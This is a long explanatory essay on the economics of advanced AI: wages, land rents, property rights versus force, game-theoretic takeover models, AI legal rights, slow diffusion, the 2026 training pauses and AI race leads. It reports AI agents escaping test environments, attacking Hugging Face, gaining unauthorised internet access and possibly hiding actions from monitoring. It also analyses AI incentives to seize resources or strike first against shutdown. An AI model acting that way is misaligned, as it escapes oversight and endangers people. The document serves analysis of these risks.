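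Newman asked why someone who ruled the planet and cared only about material wealth would use land and electricity to keep people alive rather than to build chip factories and solar farms. Smith compared this to the textbook case in which one person owns everything and the rest starve.

Adding land to the standard production function shows how serious the problem could be, as Barnett explains. Suppose

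*Y* = *A* × *L*^0.6 × *K*^0.3 × *W*^0.1,

where *L* now includes both human and AI workers, *K* is equipment and *W* is land. (The exponents are only illustrative.) If workers and equipment both increase a thousandfold while land and technology stay the same, output rises about 500-fold and the wage falls by half. That may not sound catastrophic, and technology that doubled productivity would restore the wage completely. But the rent on land has risen about 500-fold, so the same wage buys only a thousandth as much land. Doubling productivity does not help with that, because rents double too.

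Trammell considers this pressure weak at present because natural resources account for a small share of spending, but he limits that judgement to economies not too different from today's. Barnett expects new technology to keep wages up for some time, but limits on land and energy to push them down eventually. He guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within a hundred. He notes that without AGI, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because workers die and the shortage of labour raises wages again. If AIs can replace the lost workers at a lower cost, that shortage doesn't occur and wages can stay below subsistence.

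One defender of comparative advantage argues that people differ from horses in important ways: they can use new tools, they are not perfect substitutes for AI as horses were for engines, and they own the AI and will spend the proceeds partly on each other. He adds that less skilled workers have already had to compete with millions of more capable people as populations grew and markets widened, and their incomes rose. But each of those competitors also needed food and housing, so none could work for less than it cost to keep a person alive, whereas an AI might. When a reader objected that guaranteed work would not ensure that people could eat, the defender agreed.

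In the introduction to his 2026 repost, Smith says many readers missed that he had said only that good jobs were possible. He writes that the economic danger is that AI will "gobble up all the land and energy", not that it will take all the jobs. He therefore favours some legal limit on data centres, though perhaps not the hard cap that Senator Bernie Sanders wants. Within a week of the original post, he had already told Newman that limiting the energy used by data centres was the one regulation needed to stop AI from crowding people out.

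Such a limit would reserve energy for people, but it would be less effective at keeping AI scarce, because better software lets the same electricity do more work. It would also reduce output. Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation could benefit workers considerably, but would mean giving up a growing fraction of output. Smith's defence of human jobs therefore depends on a government willing to give up some of that output.

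### Work that people want other people to do

Customers may insist on a human even when a machine could do the job. Korinek and Suh call such jobs "nostalgic" and give priests and judges as examples. Thompson and colleagues mention athletes, since spectators care about human struggle and achievement. Chess programs have long been better than any human, but people still pay to watch the best human players.

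These jobs could sustain wages even if they received only a small share of spending. Labour receives about 60% of American output, so if output rose tenfold, workers could earn as much in total as they do now from human services that made up only 6% of it. However, in sport and chess a few stars earn well while most players earn nothing. A preference for people may also weaken as AI improves, and Restrepo asks whether parents would really keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch.

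Some human work may last because machines remain bad at it. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, considers physical work, which often takes computers far more computation than mathematics does. In his model, if some essential physical tasks can never be automated, workers keep a fixed share of income however much compute there is. If those tasks can be automated but require a great deal of compute, workers keep that share only until enough compute is available. In his example, machines take over mental work after about 12 years and physical work after 92, but the dates mean little because the hypothetical economy has only about half a million workers.

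*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) objects to Restrepo on different grounds, arguing that the real bottleneck is the human effort needed to verify AI's work. Without enough checking, AI agents would produce work that looks valuable but is not. The need for checking could support many jobs for as long as people are the best or only trusted checkers, but this argument does not explain why an AI as capable as Restrepo assumes could not do the checking too.

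### When low wages become a catastrophe

A severe fall in wages could turn into a catastrophe if people had no other income and markets directed food or energy elsewhere. Smith mentions a famine that killed millions in India in the late nineteenth century. Historians think that growing cash crops for richer buyers far away made it worse.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a subtler danger, which they call gradual disempowerment. Workers can strike, and a government that taxes wages needs people to be healthy, educated and reasonably willing to cooperate. It also needs soldiers and officials. If AI removed those needs, voters could still object, but those who profited from AI would have more and more money to influence elections and public opinion.

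One reply is that people can have an income and political influence without wages. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, yet governments are reluctant to offend them. Trammell expects most people eventually to live on investments or redistribution. He thinks full automation could even reduce inequality, because governments now limit taxes on productive people for fear that they will work less, and taxes would not make robots work less. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing the returns. Smith proposed to Newman that governments nationalize natural resources and distribute the proceeds through a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend from the state's oil wealth.

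If output were ten times what it is today, a tenth of it would equal everything the economy now produces, so there would be enough money to support people. Getting governments to keep paying would be harder. Pensioners today vote alongside workers who expect to grow old, and their governments still depend on human soldiers, police and taxpayers. In 2016 Alaska's governor cut that year's dividend to residents by about half to help close a budget gap, even though Alaskans could vote him out and the state still needed their work. People who depended entirely on such a dividend, in a state that could run without them, would have only the vote to protect them, and only as long as those who controlled the machines respected the result.

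People would therefore be safest if they secured shares in AI, or legal rights to its income, while their work still gives them bargaining power. Even then, these claims would have value only if whoever holds power honours them.

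## Trade, property rights and force

Most economic models assume that whoever holds power will honour other people's claims, so nobody can take anything without the owner's consent. Steven Byrnes challenges this assumption in his fourth complaint about economics, which is that it dwells on trade when a powerful AI might do better by killing people and taking their property. If he is right, the mistake bears directly on human survival, whatever happens to growth or wages.

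### How the models exclude robbery

In the standard model of exchange, each person starts with some goods and trades at market prices until she has the mix she likes best among those she can afford. Her only limit is that

value of what she ends up with ≤ value of what she started with.

This budget constraint rules out theft. Someone who wants more bread has to sell something to pay for it, because robbing the baker is not an option in the model. The underlying assumption is that property rights are enforced perfectly and at no cost, which does little harm if the question is the price of bread in a well-policed town. But Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, point out that economists rarely state this assumption or even notice that they are making it.

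*A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk*, a blog post written mainly for sceptical economists, changes the standard model by making one of the traders a superintelligent AI that can kill all the others and take their goods before trading begins. The AI always wants more of every good. The post shows that there is always an equilibrium in which the AI kills everybody, and that no other equilibrium is better for the AI. This is because the AI owns everything after killing everyone, and no peaceful trade could leave it with more. Sparing people is equally good for the AI only if it would get everything it wanted anyway, which might include all the Earth's land and air.

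The post's author admits that adding such a move feels almost like cheating. The attack always succeeds, the attacker loses nothing by it, and nobody produces anything. One reader asked for a version with production, because people might have a comparative advantage in making some of what the AI wants, and they could not make it if they were killed. Even so, the exercise shows that the traders in the original model keep the peace because they have no alternative. Anyone who expects a powerful AI to keep the peace needs another reason, for example that it would be defeated, that it would lose more than it gained by fighting, or that it would not want what people have.

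### Economists on conflict

Byrnes's complaint fairly describes introductory courses, but economists have made it themselves. In *The Dark Side of the Force*, Jack Hirshleifer distinguishes between making a living by producing things to exchange and making one by taking what others have produced. In his 1993 presidential address to the Western Economic Association, he said mainstream economics had almost entirely overlooked the second. The words "crime", "war" and "politics" do not appear in the index of Alfred Marshall's *Principles of Economics*, for decades the leading textbook in English. Hirshleifer thought economists could analyse taking with the same tools as production and exchange, since a robber also weighs costs against benefits.

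Economists who study conflict often use a contest function, which converts each side's effort into its chance of winning. In the simplest version that Skaperdas and Vaidya use, if an AI puts effort *a* into fighting and humans put in effort *h*, then

AI's chance of winning = *a* / (*a* + *h*).

An AI that puts in nine times as much effort as humans wins 90% of the time, but to win 99% of the time it needs 99 times as much. In another version of the model, one side has an advantage, such as better weapons. If each unit of the AI's effort counts as much as ten units of human effort, the AI needs only about ten times as much effort as humans for a 99% chance of winning.

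### When fighting beats trade

Suppose the world's wealth is 100, of which an AI holds 80 and humans hold 20. Trade would raise the AI's wealth to 83. A fight would destroy 10, and the winner would take the remaining 90. An AI that cared only about its expected wealth would attack if

chance of winning × 90 > 83,

which means a chance above about 92%.

| AI's chance of winning | Expected wealth from fighting | Wealth from trading | AI's choice |
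|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81 | 83 | Trade |
| 99% | 89.1 | 83 | Attack |

The AI gains 3 from trade in both rows, so showing that an AI would benefit from trading with people is not enough to show that it would leave them alive.

The AI could also use its strength to get resources from humans without fighting. With a 99% chance of losing, humans can expect only 0.9 from a war, so they would do better to hand over 7 of their 20. The AI would then have 90, slightly more than it expects from fighting, and humans would keep 13 plus whatever they gained from trade. Hirshleifer observes that what a nation can achieve by diplomacy depends largely on what would happen in a war. But paying the AI only works if it keeps its word, and once it had grown stronger, it could take the other 13.

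The example treats trade as a single event. If the AI gained 3 every year, four years of trade would be worth more to it, ignoring interest, than a war it had a 99% chance of winning. But human help may lose value as AI improves. If the yearly gain halved each year, the total would never exceed 6, and the AI would still do better by attacking.

The AI might also worry about its reputation, since other AIs could refuse to deal with one that robs its trading partners. This would deter it only if other AIs survived and cared what had happened to humans. Caution could deter it too, because an AI that dreaded losing everything might not accept even a 1% risk of doing so. However, an AI that expected people to switch it off would face that risk even if it didn't attack. The AI may also have aims other than wealth, such as caring about people, or wanting something that people would try to prevent,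 in which case it could attack even if doing so made it poorer.

### Why AIs might respect property

Robin Hanson argues that whether future machines share our laws should worry us more than whether they share our values. In 2009 he compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to offer the locals, but they can live well as long as the locals respect their property. Hanson expects AIs to trade with one another, so they would need contracts and secure property too. If AIs used the same legal system to keep the peace with humans, robbing humans would undermine the system they relied on.

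This argument is strong if there are many AIs and none can overpower the rest. In rich countries, old people own much property that they could not physically defend, yet younger people rarely band together to take it. A worker who supported such a seizure would weaken the rules that protect her own savings, and she will be old herself one day. An AI would also have reason to preserve the rules that protect its own property, but it will never become human, so it would not expect to need the protection that humans do. The argument also assumes that no AI suddenly gains a lead large enough to do without the others.

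In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, Noah Smith expects that an AI able to control the physical world would see coexistence as a better long-term bet than genocide, because smarter people and richer societies tend to be more peaceful. *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* (2025), a set of excerpts on Marginal Revolution, gives two more of his reasons for expecting peace. An AI that could rewrite its own desires could make itself content with little, and would then have no use for all the world's land and energy. Developing outer space would also reduce competition for resources, because space is much less hostile to computers than to people.

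Smith's evidence about rich societies is mixed, because Britain was among the richest countries in the world while it was conquering much of Africa. His point about desires is a real challenge to the model with killing, which assumes that the AI always wants more. But an AI with a goal has a reason not to rewrite that goal, just as a mother would refuse a pill that made her stop caring about her children. *A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk* is optimistic about building AIs that can be satisfied, but warns that AIs without such limits would outcompete them. Smith himself says he knows of no law of the universe that would stop a superintelligent AI from killing everyone.

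### Legal rights for AIs

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes changing the law so that AIs have more to gain from peace. AIs are currently property, so an owner whose AI has different goals has a strong incentive to retrain it or switch it off, and the state will help. A capable AI that expects this has a strong incentive to strike first. Threatening to punish it does little to deter it, because it already expects to lose almost everything.

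They describe the situation with a table of payoffs, in which a human "attack" includes shutting the AI down or retraining it.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each, although each could have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

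One possible remedy is to give AIs a right not to be deleted. Salib and Goldstein think this would be unreliable, since everything it gives AIs comes at the expense of humans, who would be tempted to take it back. There may also be no level of protection that works. Suppose the payoff for attacking a peaceful opponent were 3,999 instead of 5,000. Humans would have to give up at least 1,000 of that to stop the AI from fighting back, which would leave them with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AI alone.

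They would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations already can. A contract between humans and AIs not to exterminate each other would be useless, because nobody would be left to sue if one side broke it. But courts could enforce many small bargains, such as computing power in exchange for a cancer treatment. Each bargain would benefit both sides, and the prospect of more would make peace increasingly valuable. Because AIs would own property, courts could also penalize them by taking it.

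Suppose trade raised the table's payoff from peace to 6,000 each. Attacking a peaceful partner would no longer be worthwhile, since it would yield only 5,000. But each side would still attack if it expected the other to, because attacking would then yield 1,000 and staying peaceful would yield nothing. Trade could therefore make peace possible, but each side would still have to trust the other not to attack.

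That trust could be fragile if AI were improving quickly. People who expected an AI to become stronger than them would have a reason to attack while they could still win. Salib and Goldstein call this a Thucydides Trap and mention the First World War as a possible example. They think the benefits of trade would help humans and AIs avoid the trap, and note that economically interdependent countries are less likely to fight. However, Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

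The proposal is meant for "moderately powerful" AIs, which have some chance of escaping human control but would risk a great deal in an all-out conflict. In the earlier example, if legal rights raised the AI's gain from trade from 3 to 10, it would have 90 by trading and would keep the peace even with a 99% chance of winning. But the same rights would let it accumulate money and computing power, which could improve its chance of winning. Salib and Goldstein conclude that the incentives for peace would usually outweigh this danger. They accept that an AI strong enough to reliably overpower humanity might not need anything from people or have any reason to fear them. They also don't claim to solve the separate problem of people who use AI to kill.

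### When people's land is worth more than their work

Colonial history shows how a stronger group can respect property among its own members while taking it from others. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, Smith compares AI taking over a fully automated economy to what European settlers did to Native American civilization. By the late 1820s the Cherokee in Georgia had a written constitution, and many of them farmed and traded with their neighbours. In 1832 the United States Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but Georgia distributed the land to white settlers by lottery that same year. In 1838 soldiers began forcing most of the remaining Cherokee to move west, and thousands died.

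The settlers went on respecting one another's deeds, so taking Cherokee land did not destroy the property system they relied on. Hanson's argument therefore requires both that AIs need the legal system and that they would find it hard to exclude humans from its protection. Excluding a group can be easy when everyone can tell who belongs to it. *A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk* notes that humans keep one another in check but still ruthlessly exploit livestock.

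Relations were generally more peaceful where Europeans wanted furs, because they needed Native hunters to supply them. Settlers who wanted farmland needed the people living on it much less. The comparison with AI is imperfect because developers can shape an AI's aims to some extent, whereas the Cherokee could not influence what settlers wanted.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of reassurances based on trade, makes the same point about comparative advantage, which makes trading better than not trading but not necessarily better than killing the other party and using its land. If the AI is certain to win, peace pays only if

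AI's gain from trade > what humans own − what the fight would destroy.

In the example, the right-hand side is 20 − 10, so the AI would have to gain more than 10 from trade, but it gains only 3. A war fought with bombs might destroy much of what the AI hoped to seize, but a pathogen would leave power stations and chip factories standing. If the fight destroyed nothing, trade would have to be worth more than 20, the value of everything humans own.

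Yudkowsky argues that an AI with access to the rest of the solar system would not spare the Earth just because it would hardly miss the Earth's share of the Sun's light, which is less than a billionth of the total. He compares the AI to a billionaire, who does not hand a stranger a billionth of his fortune just because he would hardly miss it. Some billionaires do give money away, but because they care about the recipients or about how they look to others, and an AI might care about neither.

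People can also protect themselves by making an attack less likely to succeed, for example by securing laboratories and computer networks. This takes much more effort against an opponent that is already far ahead. With the simple contest function, humans facing an AI with a 99% chance of winning would have to increase their defensive effort more than eightfold to lower that chance to 92%, the point at which attacking stops being worthwhile. If the AI increased its own effort in response, they would have to increase theirs even more.

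## Slow diffusion and institutions that adapt

Important technologies have usually taken decades to spread from their first users through the economy, a process economists call diffusion. Many economists therefore expect there to be enough time to secure laboratories and computer networks. They also expect firms, laws and habits to adapt as AI spreads, so that people correct mistakes before they become disasters.

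### Why the electric motor took forty years

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. By 1900, only 3% of homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* takes these figures from the economic historian Paul David, whose *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) used the history of electrification to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity.

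A steam-powered factory had one large engine, and the machines that needed the most power had to stand close to it. As History News Network explains, factory owners at first just replaced the steam engine with an electric one, and productivity barely improved. The gains came later, when owners moved production onto a single floor, arranged the machines in the order of the work and gave each worker a small motor. Workers who could start and stop their own machines made more decisions, so they needed more training and different contracts. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) dates the surge in American manufacturing productivity to the years after the First World War.

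*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains why official figures can mislead in the meantime. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a day, and it moves ten of them to redesigning how the firm works. Output falls to 90. Measured productivity falls too, because statisticians count the ten workers' hours but not the new design. When the redesign later raises output to 120, the figures exaggerate the improvement, because part of it is the return on the uncounted investment. Measured productivity therefore dips before it rises, like the letter J. The paper estimates that counting such investments related to computer hardware and software would have put American productivity 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017.

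Because of the J-curve, economists have reason to expect slow measured gains from AI, so slow gains are poor evidence that little is changing.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

The best-known application of this history to AI is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean like electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. Many economists share this view, and James Pethokoukis relies on much the same history.

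Narayanan and Kapoor divide the spread of a technology into four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and organizations and laws change to make the most of them. Faster research shortens only the first stage. Hospitals and regulators have good reason to move slowly in the later ones, because a product that does well in tests can fail in use. For example, the health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its predictions relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

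The two also argue that AI's risks, like its benefits, arise mainly when people deploy it, so the speed of AI research matters little for safety. Organizations trust a system with important decisions only after it has done well at minor ones. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay, argues that AI's effects may be gradual at first even if AI is not continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is fair, because both sides predict a slow start. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world with AI far more advanced than today's, and they do not claim to know what comes after it.

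### Adoption by firms, consumers and AI laboratories

Adoption by firms still looks slow. AI Frontiers, citing the US Census Bureau, reported in May 2026 that fewer than 10% of firms in most sectors had adopted AI. Health care shows why, since a hospital that wants AI to read scans has to deal with medical device rules, malpractice law, insurers' payment codes and state licensing boards. Unlike electricity, AI could speed up its own adoption by doing some of the compliance work, but the Census figures do not yet show a large effect.

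Consumers adopted generative AI faster. By August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults had used it. Personal computers took three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that most people used AI only occasionally, for between 0.5% and 3.5% of all working hours, or an average of 12 to 84 minutes per worker in a 40-hour week. In a 2025 guide to their essay, they add that a company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight without many of them using it. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that "think" before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day.

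AI companies face fewer of these obstacles. Their staff know the technology, much of their work is already done in software, and they don't have to wait for customers to reorganize. Before OpenAI resumed its most advanced training on 1 October 2026, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its test environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web relies on. In late November, the newsletter *AI #196* reported that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers unproven since 1859. Neither result depended on how many hospitals or shops use AI.

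### Which dangers have to wait for adoption

Whether slow diffusion protects people depends on what has to spread before the harm can occur.

| Danger | What has to happen first | Does slow adoption delay it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mass displacement of workers | Many employers reorganize around AI | Yes |
| Dependence on AI for food, power or government | Many organizations hand over work and lose the ability to take it back | Yes |
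| Takeover by AI | AI gains control of enough machines, money or people | Partly |
| Misuse by one person | That person gets access to one capable model | Hardly |
| Escape during testing | A developer builds and tests a capable model | No |

Narayanan and Kapoor accept the point about misuse, writing in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their optimism about misuse rests instead on the view that defenders can gain as much from AI as attackers do. For years, freely available programs have found software flaws far faster than people can, and these programs became mainly defensive tools. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that their arguments about the economy and about safety hardly overlap, and that a reader can consistently accept one set without the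 other.

Slow adoption can even make misuse more dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor think freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones, and they list schools, hospitals and power grids among the systems with weak defences. If an attacker can download an equally capable model six months after the best one is released, but a hospital takes two years from that release to install defences, the hospital is exposed for 18 months.

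The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test, is harder to reconcile with the claim that risks arise mainly from deployment. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, notes that the model was unreleased, so no customer had adopted it. It ran on OpenAI's own computers throughout, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026). Testing did expose the behaviour before anyone relied on the model, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but the test itself caused the harm. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist quoted by Scientific American, said that such tests had been normal for years but that the models had become more powerful.

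### When people can learn from mistakes

People usually learn to use a dangerous technology safely by making mistakes and correcting them. This works if they can see the mistakes, survive them, and respond faster than the damage grows.

Aviation meets all three conditions. Crashes are impossible to miss, investigators can usually find the cause, and most of the world is unharmed. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people. Regulators around the world grounded the model within days of the second crash, and American regulators kept it grounded for 20 months while Boeing changed the flight-control software. After decades of such corrections, flying is dozens of times safer per passenger than it was in the 1970s. Even so, the fault behind the first 737 MAX crash went uncorrected and caused the second.

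The ozone treaty is more encouraging, because governments acted before most of the harm had occurred. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to cut production of the gases in the Montreal Protocol two years later. The damage was slow and measurable, a small number of companies made the gases, and substitutes were feasible. Governments had 13 years between the first warning and the treaty, several times as long as the period since the release of ChatGPT. The ozone layer over Antarctica will probably not recover fully until the 2060s.

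The 2008 financial crisis met the conditions much less well. Banks had spread the risk of bad home loans through such complicated securities that few people knew who would bear the losses. Lenders panicked within days of the investment bank Lehman Brothers failing on 15 September. Congress approved a $700 billion rescue on 3 October, which was fast for a legislature. The financial system survived, but American unemployment reached 10% a year later. Regulators then tightened the rules for banks, so institutions did adapt, but only after millions of people had lost their jobs.

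If damage spreads faster than people can react, they have to prepare the response in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of circuit breakers, which regulators expanded after the Flash Crash of 2010 so that trading in a share stops automatically when its price moves too far. Such a rule works only for failures that someone has anticipated.

Institutions could fail to adapt to different AI dangers for different reasons. A gradual loss of human control would be slow enough to correct, but hard to see, because no single event like a crash would reveal it. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar difficulty with social media, where researchers still dispute which harms the companies' algorithms caused and regulators have been slow to act. An engineered pathogen would be noticed once people fell ill, but it could spread faster than anyone could make a vaccine. Human extinction would leave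 no one to learn from the disaster.

### What a bankrupt company cannot pay

Economists often recommend liability because a company that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it. A court does not need to know in advance which precautions are best. Self-driving cars offer some support for this approach. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that Waymo, which had a strong safety record, pulled ahead of Cruise, which had a worse one, partly because Cruise lost its licence. A regulator rather than a court imposed that penalty, but the incentive is similar.

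However, a company cannot pay more than it has. If *p* is the chance of an accident, *H* the harm it would do and *W* the company's assets, the most the company can expect to pay is

*p* × (*H* or *W*, whichever is smaller).

Suppose an AI company worth $500 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of harm, and could halve that risk by spending $20 billion. The precaution would reduce the expected harm by $50 billion, so it is worth buying. But it would reduce the company's expected payment by only $2.5 billion, so a company that cared only about profit would not buy it. Making the legal rules stricter would not help, because the company would already lose everything if the harm occurred.

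Compulsory insurance can increase the money available to victims, and it gives insurers a reason to inspect what they cover. But insurers can go bankrupt too. In 2008 the insurer AIG could not pay the compensation it had promised investors for losses on mortgage securities, so the Federal Reserve lent it up to $85 billion. Since 1957 American law has required nuclear power companies to carry insurance and has capped their liability for an accident because no insurer would cover the worst case.

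Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the eventual bankruptcy of a careless company would be little consolation if the company "might take down civilization with it". They consider such a concentration of power a bigger problem than AI accidents, and recommend spreading AI among many companies. That would reduce dependence on any one company, but a smaller company also has fewer assets to lose, and a pathogen it helped someone make would be just as harmful as one made with a larger company's help.

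### The pauses of 2026

On 18 August 2026, five weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning, which uses feedback to improve a model's behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company attributed the pause to the attack and to early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the highest level of cybersecurity risk in its safety framework. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* that Anthropic also temporarily paused some of its training.

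In September another OpenAI model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company paused training of its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

An optimist can say that institutions responded within weeks. The companies gave up valuable training time without a new law forcing them to. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes another quick response, an Nvidia-led alliance of more than 40 companies and other organizations to develop open security tools, but considers the alliance mostly a lobbying effort. The government had made OpenAI and Anthropic limit their models' cybersecurity abilities, so Hugging Face could not use their best models to defend itself and used Chinese models instead. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that restrictions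 on AI can weaken defenders.

A pessimist can say that the companies acted voluntarily and only after a break-in. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, pointed out in August that they had no formal agreement to slow down. The August pause did not prevent the September incident. In October, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

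Both accounts fit the facts. OpenAI announced its first pause about four weeks after it had traced the attack to its own agents. That was fast by government standards, and the pause may have made a repeat less likely. But it could not have limited the attack itself, which did little damage for reasons unrelated to the speed of the response.

The pessimist's account fits later events less well. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment first. If so, at least one company has slowed down before harm occurred,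 although it did so after a summer of warnings and some smaller-scale research continued.

The delay was still voluntary. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei considers voluntary measures insufficient and wants Congress to make safety requirements law. OpenAI said the same day that its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

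## Competition and the chance of a decisive lead

Many economists would expect a race this close. If the leading companies stay within a few months of one another, none should gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all the others. In a conversation summarized by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (2016), Robin Hanson said that experience in economics makes a sudden leap by one AI seem unlikely, whereas experience in computer science can make it seem likely.

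### Why ideas spread

Hanson has set out the economic argument most fully. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Progress consists of many innovations, nearly all of them tiny compared with the world economy.
2. Ideas leak, because researchers publish, change jobs and sell products that rivals can study.
3. Rivals copy what works, and copying costs less than discovery.
4. Therefore no single AI project gets far ahead of all the others.

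Hanson (2023) accepts in *AI Risk Again* that the rise of humans, farming and industry may each have come from one underlying innovation. But those were the three biggest innovations in history, and each time a large part of the world grew together.

AI research seems to take less computing power to copy than to do first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power on experiments and 10% on final training runs. A rival that learns which experiments worked can skip many of the others.

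The argument could still fail if AGI were an unusual kind of invention. In *How Different AGI Software*, Hanson says his opponents' case requires small teams that share little to produce far larger and more general innovations than software teams have before, perhaps because AGI depends more on mathematics and basic theory.

### Hanson against Yudkowsky

Hanson debated this with Eliezer Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and again in person in 2011, according to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky expected AI to "go FOOM". By this he meant, in a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, that within weeks or hours one AI would become much smarter than anything else around, and could soon deliver technology that would take people decades to develop.

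His reason was that people have invented writing and science, but their brains have hardly changed. An AI that could redesign itself would also improve its own ability to invent. He thought such an AI would be either too weak to improve itself much or strong enough for its progress to accelerate sharply.

Yudkowsky, in *Whence Your Abstractions?*, also objected to Hanson's use of history. One can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates by knowing that it has killed other people, or by knowing what it does to nerves and muscles. Yudkowsky argued that only the second method works for something new, and he thought Hanson had nearly assumed the answer by grouping self-improving AI with farming and industry. Hanson replied that thousands of researchers had tested the concepts of growth economics over decades.

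Hanson was also unpersuaded by the mathematics, because in most economies dozens of things speed each other up and the result is usually still steady exponential growth. Even 20 deep insights that each doubled an AI's effectiveness would improve it only about a millionfold, which he considered nowhere near enough for one small project to overtake the world.

In an April 2023 essay that Panickssery quotes, he put the chance of such a takeover at much less than 1%. Technical advances rarely come in one big jump, improve abilities broadly, or stay secret for long, so an advance that does all three should be rarer still. If each property had an independent one in ten chance, the combined chance would be one in a thousand. But a company that made a large, broad advance would have a strong reason to keep it secret. If a big jump had a one in ten chance and each of the other two properties then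 had an even chance, the combined chance would be one in 40.

Neither man foresaw how AI would develop. Asked whether he was using neural networks, Yudkowsky answered "emphatically not". Hanson was right that the AI systems of 2008 needed more content rather than cleverer designs, but he expected them to improve by accumulating many separate pieces of content. Instead, developers trained neural networks on vast amounts of text, and a single system learned to translate, write code and answer medical questions. That looks more like the broad advance Hanson considered rare. But several companies achieved it at nearly the same time, as one would expect from his argument about copying.

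### How long leads last

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests of language models into one score. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led the index for about a year, until February 2024. The top model has since changed 17 times, and the median model has kept the lead for about seven weeks. Some of these changes may be a company's new model overtaking its older one, since Epoch AI's list of record holders has OpenAI's o3 followed by its o3-pro.

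In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) estimate that models anyone can download have trailed the leading models by an average of four months since January, up from three in an estimate the previous October. The average gap was eight points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At the usual pace of 14 points a year, gaining eight points would take about seven months, so the leading models may have improved unusually fast in early 2026. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven.

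These figures support Noah Smith's expectation that AI will remain "very fragmented" (*Updated thoughts on AI risk*). However, they cover only models that outsiders can test. A company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased one. If one company began to pull ahead, the index might not show it until later.

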